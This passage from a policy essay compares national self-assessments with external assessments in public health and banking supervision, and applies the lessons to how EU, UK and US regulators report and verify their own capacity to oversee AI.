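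A gap between two ratings doesn't show which is right, and Bishowkarma and colleagues say there is no gold standard for this kind of capacity. They suggest that external teams apply global standards and look for capacities that work, while people rating their own country may think it is enough that a capacity exists. For example, a ministry may give itself credit for having a written epidemic plan, while an external team asks whether anyone has ever used it. But an external rating depends on who is on the team.

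Tsai and Turbat compared the earliest external evaluations with self-ratings from 2016 and 2017. The external scores were mostly 1 to 1.5 levels lower, but there was no significant gap for human resources in either year. States had already rated their human resources fairly low, at 63 out of 100 in 2016, compared with 88 for surveillance. This fits the idea that a staff shortage is easy to notice. Tsai and Turbat offer a different explanation, which is that nearly every country can point to some health workers and a training programme, whatever their quality.

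The same study examined whether governments were inflating their scores on purpose. The researchers reasoned that a free press and an active public would make this harder, so countries with stronger civil liberties should have smaller gaps. Instead, in the 2016 comparison, countries with strong civil liberties made up about 30% of those with large gaps and only 6% of those with small ones. More developed countries were more likely to have large gaps, and once the researchers controlled for development, civil liberties had no clear effect.

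Tsai and Turbat think that rich countries' many experts read the criteria differently from the outside evaluators. But they also found that some countries with few civil liberties and low development gave themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items. It is hard to believe that anyone there thought these scores were accurate. The average gap between self-ratings and outside ratings probably reflects both honest disagreement and deliberate overrating, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

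### Why the gap narrowed

The difference between the two ratings shrank a great deal over eight years, as the WHO revised both forms.

| Period | External evaluations | Matched indicators | Average excess of self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | 10 | Slightly wider |
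| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

The ratings would converge if states had come to know themselves better, which would be encouraging, but they would also converge if the forms had become clearer or if both sets of raters had learned to fill them in the same way.

The timing suggests that the gap between self-ratings and expert ratings narrowed because the forms changed. Until 2018 the self-assessment was a questionnaire that did not use the five levels, so the researchers had to compare a percentage of completed items with a level chosen by experts. Bishowkarma and colleagues cite earlier work by Kandel and others that put the gap at 18 points in 2017 and only 0.5 in 2018, the year the new form arrived. That drop is too fast to be explained by governments getting better at judging themselves. The figure for 2018 to 2020 is larger, at 8 points, and includes later data,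 but it also follows a sudden drop. For the most recent period, the researchers attribute much of the closer match to a scoring scheme in which a state has to meet the requirements of each level before it can claim the next.

The visits may also have lowered self-ratings, which fell between 2016 and 2017, before the form changed. The average for surveillance, for instance, went from 88 to 83. Tsai and Turbat suggest that countries may have adopted the visitors' standards, or may have rated themselves more carefully because experts were going to check. They add that a shortage of money could have reduced real capacity. If the expected checks were the reason, governments reported more honestly but learned nothing new about their own capacity.

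The trend also compares mostly different countries. With 108 evaluations spread over 93 states, few states can have had more than one, so the fall from 20 points to 6 does not show particular governments improving. Of the nine indicators that stayed the same throughout, seven showed a significant gap at the start and one did at the end, so the fall can't be just the result of the WHO dropping contentious indicators. However, the last period has only 22 evaluations, so a moderate gap can easily fail to reach statistical significance. In Europe, agreement got worse.

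Self-ratings are also unstable from one year to the next. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average for the WHO's Western Pacific region rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. Nine states had swings of at least 10 percentage points. Some of this may reflect real changes in capacity, since staff leave and emergency funding runs out, but laboratories and surveillance systems seldom change that fast. The remaining 6-point gap between self-ratings and external ratings is no bigger than the change in this region's average from 2022 to 2023.

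Countries' self-ratings of their capacity to control infectious disease rose in 98 of 154 countries between 2019 and 2020, although Satria, Tsai and Turbat (2022), in *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*, had expected COVID-19 to expose weaknesses and lower the scores. Most of the countries whose scores rose had weak governments by the study's measure, while high-income countries were the largest group among the 56 whose scores did not rise. The researchers think that richer countries may have reassessed themselves more rigorously and that poorer ones may have received money to build new capacity. Both explanations are possible, but governments may also have been unwilling to report during a crisis that they were unprepared, and some countries may have rated themselves before the pandemic had tested them much.

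On balance, the convergence seems to come more from better forms and practised raters than from deeper self-knowledge. Better forms are still useful because a minister can now be more confident that a "level 3" from a ministry and a "level 3" from a visiting team mean roughly the same thing, though both ratings could be wrong about what the country would do in an epidemic.

### Do weak states know that they are weak?

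The two ratings differed most when their average was between 40 and 80, and agreed better below 40 and above 80. Bishowkarma and colleagues conclude that the agreement below 40 confirms real gaps. If so, this would be encouraging, and rather different from what Kruger and Dunning found among weak students.

This is less reassuring because the scale limits how far the self-rating can exceed the external score when their average is low. An external score can't be lower than 20. If the two scores average 30, the self-rating can be at most 40, or 20 points higher than the external score. If they average 60, the self-rating could be 100 and the external score 20, a difference of 80. The researchers acknowledge that the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern.

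Averaging the two scores also hides the states that matter most here, which are weak states that overrate themselves. If a state rates itself 80 and the visitors give it 20, its average is 50, which puts it in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom. A weak state can average below 40 only if it also rates itself low. The data are therefore compatible with many weak states overrating themselves badly, though they don't show that this happens. To find out, researchers would have to sort states by the external score alone, and even then regression to the mean could explain some of the pattern.

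### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic seemed to provide the outcome data needed to check both ratings. Nearly every country had rated itself, about a hundred had also been evaluated externally, and all of them then faced the same virus. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, provided a third rating. It scores countries, without needing an invitation, on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

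Early studies found that the ratings did not predict performance well. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020, found that the two outside ratings agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.82. But countries with better scores tended to have more deaths per million, though the correlations were only 0.31 and 0.37. Studies of the self-ratings also found no clear link with outcomes.

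One reason is that well-prepared countries record more of their deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9%. At those rates, if two countries each lost 1,000 people per million, one would report 750 and the other 90, and the country with better surveillance would appear to have about eight times the death rate. Hospitals that report their safety incidents conscientiously look worse for the same reason.

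Age also confounds the comparison. Older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19, and rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher preparedness scores. Ledesma and colleagues corrected for undercounting and then for age, holding national income constant throughout. The table gives their results for the external evaluations, 300 days into each country's epidemic. Each row shows the difference in death rates associated with a 10% higher score.

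| Measure of deaths | Difference in death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 6% higher | 7% lower to 21% higher |
| Estimated total deaths | 8% lower | 19% lower to 5% higher |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 15% lower | 25% lower to 3% lower |

With both corrections, higher scores go with lower death rates. But the result depends on modelled estimates of deaths, because nobody counted them all. One of the researchers works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the Global Health Security Index. The team also found that countries with higher scores had more complete death counts when it used its main source of mortality estimates, but it found no such link using estimates from the WHO or The Economist.

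A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), had already reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and also corrected for undercounting, using estimates from the same institute. It measured a country's performance by how many people caught the virus and what share of those people died, adjusting for factors such as age, income, season and altitude. Neither the external evaluations nor the index had a meaningful association with either measure, but countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

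The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bollyky and colleagues tested 28 possible influences, so to limit chance findings they accepted a link only if its p-value was below 0.0018. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed.) The confidence interval in the last row of the table corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.01, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but would have failed the stricter one. The periods also differ, since the association in the later study was strongest in the first 100 days, before vaccines, while the earlier study's main analysis covered 21 months.

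In Goldschmidt (2022), *The Global Health Security Index*, the correlation between index scores and deaths in major EU countries and the UK changed so much over time that a researcher could have chosen a date to support almost any view of the index. At first, higher scores went with more deaths, with a correlation of 0.52. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.55.

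A link between higher ratings and better outcomes may not mean that the ratings measured preparedness. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 countries with complete monthly records and found that those with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, which suggests that much of it came from rich countries having both better scores and fewer deaths. This isn't conclusive, because splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes any real link harder to detect.

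Finally, a country can have a capacity and not use it. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that the scores leave out political leadership and public trust, without which laboratories and plans achieve little. They also reject judging the assessments by how well they predict deaths. In their view, the assessments exist to identify gaps that countries can fill, and states can't hold each other to account for having good leaders.

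This is a fair defence of the forms, but if the scores don't predict performance, a government can't cite a good score as evidence that the country is ready. The claim that the assessments find the important gaps also needs testing, because an overall score could be about right while the list of weaknesses behind it is wrong.

### Outbreaks of known diseases

The ratings predict outcomes better for more familiar threats. In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that, among 91 countries, those with higher external scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, after adjustment for age, wealth, access to health care and other factors. For COVID-19, countries with higher scores had significantly more reported deaths three months into the pandemic, and there was no significant difference after six and twelve months.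 A later study of 96 countries, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, found much the same contrast.

Undercounting could explain some of this contrast, since COVID-19 deaths were especially hard to count. Jain and colleagues offer another explanation. The external evaluations check that a country has diagnostic tests, procedures and surveillance systems, but pay less attention to how good these are or how fast the country could expand them. Checking that they are in place may be enough for measles or cholera, where tests already exist and doctors know what to do. In April 2020, the United States had carried out nearly 4 million COVID-19 tests and Nigeria nearly 7,000. The quality of either country's routine laboratory work had little to do with this difference.

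This should worry anyone who wants to use such ratings for frontier AI. People who write capability forms can only ask about skills that past problems have shown to be necessary.

*Are countries' self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?* (Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul, 2020) also tested the self-ratings directly. The researchers collected 907 reports of outbreaks in 2016 and classed each as well or badly controlled. The odds that an outbreak was badly controlled were 7.8 times as high in countries with low self-ratings for 2016 as in countries with high ones. With the 2017 self-ratings, the odds were 2.2 times as high. Another study, which Satria and colleagues cite, linked a 10% higher score with 14 to 20% fewer disease events that crossed borders.

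Self-ratings give some information about how countries rank, even though they are too generous. In the outbreak study, a "low" rating for 2016 meant anything below about 89 out of 100, and the top third of countries gave themselves at least 97.6. Taken literally, these scores would mean that most countries had almost nothing left to fix.

I would not rely much on the exact odds, however, because the measure of control was crude. Any outbreak reported on the WHO's website counted as out of control, even a single striking case, and three diseases accounted for more than half of the reports. Governments that suppress news of outbreaks would also have seemed to control them better than they did.

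### The same test in banking

Banking supervisors have their own international standard, which allows the same comparison in a field closer to AI regulation. The Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) lists 29 principles for an effective supervisory system. The first 13 cover the supervisor's powers, responsibilities and functions, and the others cover the rules banks should have to follow. Assessors grade a country on each principle, from compliant to non-compliant.

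The Basel Committee does not assess countries itself. Its original method (Basel Committee, 1999) said that it lacked the resources, and that countries themselves or outside parties usually carried out assessments. The main outside assessors are the IMF and the World Bank. The country's authorities first assess themselves against the principles and send the result to the visiting team. Guidance published on Better Regulation, a legal information service, calls this self-assessment "an essential element in the process".

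To find out whether good grades go with sound banks, Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, compared countries' grades with the condition of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured soundness with the Z-score, which is usually calculated like this:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

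For example, a bank has a Z-score of 5 if it earns an average of 1% on its assets, with a standard deviation of 2%, and has capital worth 9% of its assets. Its returns would have to fall five standard deviations below their average to wipe out its capital. Neither the overall grade nor the grades on particular principles were robustly associated with banks' Z-scores. The overall grade was also not associated with a safer banking system as a whole.

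*Banking on the principles*, an earlier study by Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel (2008), was a little more positive. It found that the rating agency Moody's rated banks as financially stronger in countries that complied with the principles on information provision. The other principles made no robust difference. Demirgüç-Kunt explains in a World Bank blog post that information provision means banks keep records that give supervisors a true picture of their finances, and regularly publish fair accounts.

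This makes sense, because good records help everyone who checks a bank, including people outside the supervisor. But a Moody's rating is another outside opinion, and an agency that works largely from published accounts may give better ratings simply because the accounts are good. Results with Z-scores were broadly similar, which eases this concern somewhat, but the larger study three years later did not find a robust effect for any principle.

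The lack of a link doesn't prove the grades are worthless. A country that has just had a banking crisis may tighten its supervision while its banks are still weak, which would hide any benefit. Z-scores are also a flawed measure of safety. If the bank in the example had earned steady profits in a long boom, with a standard deviation of 0.5% instead of 2%, its Z-score would have been 20, and it would have looked safest just before the boom ended.

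A single grade also leaves out most of what the assessors wrote. Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) therefore used text mining in *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision*, a study for the IMF, to identify the successes and problems that assessors described. They also studied how grades had changed and how they related to bank fragility. Using the descriptions is probably better than relying on grades alone, because governments can use a description of a weakness to decide what to do about it.

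### How raters can agree and both be wrong

Agreement between an institution and its assessors doesn't confirm that both are right unless they make their mistakes independently, and in public health and banking they don't. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) reports that an external health evaluation also begins with the country's own self-assessment, followed by a one-week visit. A team with a week to cover 19 technical areas will find it much easier to correct the answers on the form than to think of questions the form left out.

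The Global Health Security Index uses measures from the external evaluations, so the two outside health ratings are not independent either. Their correlation of 0.82 partly reflects this shared material.

Such a correlation can be high even if neither rating tracks real capacity well, as a simple model shows. Suppose countries' ratings differ because of real differences in capacity, errors that both raters share, and errors that each rater makes alone. The correlation between the raters is then the share of the variance that comes from real capacity and shared errors together. The correlation of either rater with real capacity is the square root of the share that comes from real capacity alone.

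| | Real capacity | Shared errors | Individual errors | Correlation between raters | Correlation with real capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 82% | 0% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Large shared errors | 20% | 62% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Someone who saw only the two sets of ratings could not tell these cases apart. Training the raters to be more consistent would not help, because it would reduce only their individual errors.

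The 62% in the second row is a shared blind spot. The Irish authorities and the IMF had one about property prices in 2006, when they agreed that Ireland's banks were sound. Health raters may have had one about scale and public trust, since their forms covered neither in much depth. The health ratings predicted performance against COVID-19 poorly, which is consistent with a shared blind spot but doesn't prove one, because other factors also affected the comparison.

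### When insiders and outsiders disagree

Disagreement between self-ratings and outside ratings is visible, but it still needs interpreting. In 2015 a panel reviewing the capability of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission compared the views of the regulator's leaders with those of outside stakeholders. On some questions the two groups' shares of favourable answers differed by more than 50 percentage points. One was how well the regulator responded to emerging risks, which is close to what governments want to know about AI regulators.

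If 80% of the leaders thought the regulator did well, a difference that large means fewer than 30% of the stakeholders did. This gap is far bigger than the one in the health data, but the two aren't comparable because this one is in how many people approve and the health one is in how high a score people give.

Either the leaders or the stakeholders could have been wrong. A regulator's stakeholders include firms it has investigated or fined, and consumers who expect it to prevent losses it has no power to prevent. Stakeholders also see little of its confidential work. But the leaders had reputations to protect, and they heard about emerging risks mainly through the organisation whose alertness they were rating. Opinion surveys can't show which group was right. To find out, someone would have to list risks that did emerge and check when the regulator first noticed each one.

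Sometimes a supervisor and its outside assessors agree on the facts but disagree about whether there is a gap. New Zealand's central bank, which supervises the country's banks, long relied on public disclosure, market pressure and formal assurances from bank directors, and made little use of the on-site inspections that supervisors elsewhere consider routine. IMF assessors treated this as a shortcoming under the Basel Core Principles. The central bank saw it as a policy choice, because it did not want the public to think that the state had checked every bank and would stand behind it.

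An assessor who applies the same standard to every body can count something as a gap even when a particular body doesn't need it for its duties. For example, a small country's AI regulator might decide to rely on another government's tests of frontier models and employ no testers. An outside assessor would record a missing skill, but the regulator could reasonably reply that it never intended to do its own testing.

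But the Financial Services Authority could have said the same about its light supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland. A regulator that calls an omission a policy knows what it has left out, but may not understand what it will miss as a result. If a supervisor has rarely inspected a bank, few of its staff know what an inspection would have found.

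## What do AI regulators report about their own gaps, and who checks?

AI regulation has nothing like the WHO's paired ratings yet. The EU and the UK have asked regulators to describe what they lack, the EU through a standing legal duty and the UK through a request in 2024. In the United States, most such requests come from auditors. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires AI companies to report on their models but does not require the state to report on its own competence.

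| | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Member states | Money and staff of their AI authorities, and whether these are adequate | European Commission, then the AI Board | A list of areas of expertise in the AI Act | The Board may discuss the reports and make recommendations |
| UK | Regulators the government chose | Current AI capability compared with what they need | The public | Each regulator's own view of its needs | Nobody routinely, though parliamentary committees sometimes ask |
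| US (federal) | Agencies under audit | Whatever the auditors ask about | Congress, through GAO | Varies with the audit | GAO |
| California | AI companies | Their safety practices and serious incidents | The state and the public | Mostly the companies' own safety frameworks | State bodies |

### The EU's resource reports

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires member states to give their AI authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities' permanent staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and must know the relevant standards and laws. Each state must review these competence and resource requirements every year.

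The report that states send to the Commission, first due on 2 August 2025, is narrower. It has to cover only the authorities' financial and human resources and whether they are adequate. A government could read "human resources" as including skills. It could also comply by reporting how many posts its authority has filled and that it considers the budget sufficient, even if none of the staff have technical expertise.

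The Commission did little to narrow the range of possible answers. In June 2025 it wrote to all 27 governments to remind them of the deadline. The letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is public because Estonia puts official correspondence in an online register. In the annex, the Commission asks detailed questions about which authorities each state has chosen, under what law and with what powers. The only sentence on resources repeats the Act's wording and gives no form or scale for the answer.

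The European Commission came closer to asking about skill in the annex's questions on notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the private bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. It asked how these authorities secure enough competent staff, and what expertise they have in information technology, AI and law. It didn't ask the same about market surveillance authorities, which investigate AI systems already on the market.

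In public health, most of the gap between governments' self-ratings and outside ratings disappeared after the WHO gave governments a form that defined each rating level. Without such definitions, two governments can both call their resources "adequate" and mean different things.

None of the 2025 resource reports appears to be public, nor does any count of the states that filed on time. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of national contact points but has no provision on publishing the reports.

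Many states could not have written a useful report, because a government that hasn't chosen an authority can't say much about its staff. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their choices a week before the deadline. It found plans for the other 14, but Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament and Germany's was an unofficial draft. The study relied on public documents, so some governments may have told the Commission more than they published. The delays continued. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight states as of March 2026.

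The Commission must pass the resource reports to the AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The Board consists of one representative from each member state, so the governments that write the reports also review them. This could work reasonably well if some states know more than others and are willing to be blunt. But nobody has a duty to visit an authority or to interview or test its staff, and governments have an obvious reason to be gentle if they expect the others to judge their own reports next.

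The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this reporting duty. The only paragraph of Article 70 marked as amended covers guidance for smaller companies. The next reports are due in August 2027, and much of what an authority needs to understand about frontier models will have changed since the first reports.

### The AI Office

Article 70 applies to national authorities, so it doesn't cover the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the Office's powers and resources by August 2028. The Commission will be assessing part of itself, much as the Federal Reserve Board did when it assessed the San Francisco Fed's supervision.

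*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* explains that the Office draws on the staff of the Commission's digital policy department. This makes the Office's staffing difficult to measure, because the department can lend people part-time or move them elsewhere. A headcount would need to identify who works on AI models full time.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office take over from member states the supervision of some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission estimated that leaving this work with the member states would take 117 full-time staff, or four or five per country if spread evenly. The estimate may well be right, but the Commission was using it to argue for a bigger role for its own office. It also covers only the number of posts, so a country could fill all of them and still have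 nobody who can test a model.

National authorities can ask for help from a scientific panel of up to 60 specialists, who must be independent of AI companies. The panel should help with gaps they have already identified, but it assists them at their request, so an authority has to notice that it needs help. The examiners who missed Madoff's fraud never asked the colleagues who could have helped.

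### What UK regulators say they lack

The UK government had evidence of gaps among its regulators two years before it asked them for statements. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) reported on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. The government's Office for AI commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, and a working group of regulators commented on it throughout.

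The study found significant gaps in readiness across the regulatory system as a whole, in individual organisations and among the people involved. Regulators were short of knowledge, skills and money. They also struggled to coordinate with one another and to change their own organisations. These findings cover both regulating AI and using it in regulators' own work, and a body might be much better at one than the other.

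Outsiders wrote the study, but its evidence on readiness came from interviews with regulators' staff, so it was closer to a self-assessment than an external assessment. Such interviews are good for finding gaps that staff have noticed but their leaders have not reported, though not gaps that nobody has noticed.

The interviewees seemed aware that they had missed things. They wanted an exercise to map where AI was in use across regulators, what risks it posed in each sector and where regulation had gaps. They also wanted a shared vocabulary for AI. A regulator that asks for such an exercise is admitting that it can't yet list its gaps, and that admission is more informative than a short list presented as complete.

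The Alan Turing Institute recommended a shared hub to train regulators, pool expertise and look for regulatory gaps, based at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The idea is sensible, but the Institute itself closely fits its description of the host. Outside assessors, like regulators, can have a stake in which gaps they find.

Donelan's 2024 letter to Ofcom was part of a wider request to key regulators. According to the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), they had to publish by 30 April an analysis of AI risks in their sectors, the steps they were taking and their plans for the next year. They also had to explain their current capability "as compared with their assessment of requirements".

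That phrase leaves each regulator to set its own standard. A regulator that underestimates its needs, as the Financial Services Authority did before 2008, will report no gap. The UK government's *Core Regulatory Skills Framework (web version)* does set a general standard for regulators' staff, listing 20 core skills in five themes. But it covers only skills that any regulator needs and leaves specialist knowledge to regulators' own standards.

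The UK went further than the EU by asking for publication. One drawback of publication is that when a regulator announces it can't inspect a certain kind of AI system, the companies that sell that kind of system find out too.

Later in 2024, a parliamentary committee called for more money for regulators' AI work, in proportion to the task, and suggested an industry levy as one source. According to Tech Monitor, the committee wanted the next government to agree the amount in consultation with regulators. The budget would therefore depend partly on regulators' own estimates of what they lacked.

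### Money, powers and the space between regulators

Three UK regulators discussed their limits before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026: the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office (which regulates data protection) and Ofcom. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they thought existing law largely covered discrimination and other harms to people's rights from AI, but that they lacked capacity.

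The equality regulator's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounted to a 35% cut in real terms. On that basis, it would need about £26 million to do what it could do in 2012. These figures are more precise than most accounts of regulatory gaps and are easy to check, but they measure only the regulator's lost buying power. They don't show whether another £9 million would buy the expertise that AI requires.

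Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said that regulation could not keep up with AI development. More staff might narrow that gap but probably wouldn't close it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, and did not accept that the law was largely in place. It said that people harmed by AI would be left without redress.

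Both sides had reasons for their views. A regulator that says it lacks money may get more. If it says it lacks powers, it may get those too, but it may also encourage ministers to create a new regulator and give it some of the old one's work. Several committee members were keen on a dedicated AI regulator, while the witnesses preferred a body to coordinate the existing ones. The committee makes recommendations about law, so it is likely to notice legal problems. These incentives don't settle who was right, but one way to find out would be to sample people harmed by AI systems and see how many could get a remedy under existing law.

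The committee also found that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI and that no single body coordinates them. If a harm falls between two regulators' remits, each can truthfully say that it has the skills for its own duties. Regulators' statements about themselves are therefore likely to miss this kind of gap, even if every statement is accurate.

### The self-assessment workbook

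*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* gives regulators a common description of what they might need, which the EU and UK requests lacked. It divides a regulator's work into stages, and the stages into activities, and sets out the capabilities each one requires.

1. It reads the framework to see what regulating AI requires.
2. It chooses how much detail it wants. A summary assessment covers the whole organisation, and more detailed assessments cover particular stages or activities.
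3. It gives each part of the assessment to people in suitable roles, who fill in an Excel workbook.
4. Managers and other decision makers use the results to discuss how to close the gaps.

The detailed assessments are probably more accurate than the summary, because people judge specific abilities better than general ones. A summary can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that, on an invented five-point scale, a regulator rates itself 4 for writing guidance, 4 for handling complaints and 1 for investigating AI systems. Its average of 3 sounds tolerable, even though the regulator can't find out whether a company is telling the truth.

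The tool's designers suggest using the detailed assessments for areas of relevance or concern. This saves time, but a regulator that examines only the areas that worry it will miss those where its confidence is misplaced. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made a similar mistake with the bank's liquidity. It would be safer to also assess in detail one or two areas picked at random from those where the regulator thinks it is strong.

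If an organisation's leaders complete the summary and its technical staff complete the detailed sheets, any disagreement between them will be on record. Two sets of answers might have made the examiners' doubts at the New York Fed harder to ignore.

Nobody outside the regulator has to see or check the workbook. But a regulator could easily give a blank copy to an outside expert, compare the two sets of answers and investigate the largest differences. If twenty regulators did this, AI governance would start to have the kind of data that public health has collected since 2016.

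### Who checks the UK's AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute is the part of the UK government that knows most about frontier models. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, credited it with world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). But the group complained that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill and has no connection to any regulator that could act on its findings.

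Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective and note that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. These findings are much better evidence than reputation, because testing can show whether a vulnerability works. They show that the institute can find faults, but not how many it misses. For example, finding 30 faults would be an excellent result if the models had 35 but a poor one if they had 300.

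The institute's access to models is also less secure than its skill, because it has no legal power to see a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how, in September 2026, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. If it had assessed its own capability that summer, it could reasonably have listed early access as a strength, and that would have become wrong within weeks even though its staff and methods had not changed.

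Parliament is the institute's most obvious outside check, but one of its committees has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director in September to complain that its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during a recess, when MPs would be away. The difficulty was probably administrative, but it shows that the committee is a long way from auditing the skills of the institute's staff.

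The same committee, under a new name, published its findings in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of safety claims
- too little control over how companies train, contain and internally use models before release
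- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee's ten gaps are mostly missing laws, powers and safeguards, and none is simply a shortage of expertise in a public body. The third comes closest, but it concerns companies' claims about their models. The committee did not propose, in any of the ten, that anyone independently verify the government's claims about its own competence.

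The report argues that the government can't manage AI safety without assembling the right skills, and that the UK will have to keep refreshing its capabilities as the technology develops. It also credits the institute's success partly to its access to talent. But MPs would need technical help to find out which faults the institute's testers overlook, whereas they can find a missing power by reading the law.

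The institute can be frank about the limits of its field. In November 2026 it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. It is easier to admit a limit that the whole field shares than to admit that one's own staff can't do something that others can.

### The US testing centre

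The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK institute therefore has up to twice as much money per employee. This matters because testing needs expensive computing and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

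These figures measure resources, but Transformer also offers a rough comparison of results. When OpenAI released its 5.6 model and Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the companies published documents describing how the models had been tested. In them, the companies credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

This comparison comes closer to ground truth than most comparisons between AI oversight bodies, because it covers the same models and doesn't depend on anyone's rating of either body. It is still imperfect, since CAISI may have tested for different dangers, had less time with the models, or reported flaws that the companies chose to leave out of their own documents. But if CAISI had rated its own testing as equal to the UK's, these results would be a good reason to ask for details.

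That kind of checking became harder in June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. While the reports were public, outside researchers could repeat CAISI's tests, dispute its methods and notice what it had left out. This helped CAISI correct its mistakes with little effort, and it was everyone else's best way to judge the quality of CAISI's work.

### Financial regulators who think their powers are enough

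The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that US financial regulators had told it their existing powers were largely sufficient to oversee AI. They could apply the laws on lending, consumer protection and risk management to a bank whether or not it used AI.

GAO agreed, except in the case of the regulator of credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers. This regulator had no authority to examine the technology companies that many credit unions rely on for AI services, and GAO thought the regulator's guidance on managing model risk lacked detail. A regulator can easily miss a gap like this if it asks only whether its powers over credit unions are adequate, because the AI may be at a technology company instead.

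A regulator's legal powers are also weak evidence of what it understands. A bank examiner may have every right to demand the documents behind an AI lending model and still not know which ones to ask for. GAO did look at skills in its 2026 audit of the US tax agency, but it is simpler to ask a regulator whether its powers are sufficient, and the regulator's lawyers can answer.

British MPs were more critical of their own financial regulators. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the regulators and the government were "not doing enough" about AI in finance, according to MLex's *UK govt, regulators 'not doing enough' on AI risks in finance* (2026). The committee wanted stress tests for shocks caused by AI. It also pointed out that the government had not yet used its existing power to bring AI firms on which the financial system depends under regulatory oversight. These firms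 therefore still had no financial supervisor, a gap that a review of legal powers would not reveal.

### California's approach

SB 53 is based on the assumption that AI companies know more than the state. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies can then verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, presents this as a way out of a dilemma. If governments regulate before they understand the risks, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, serious harm may happen first. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

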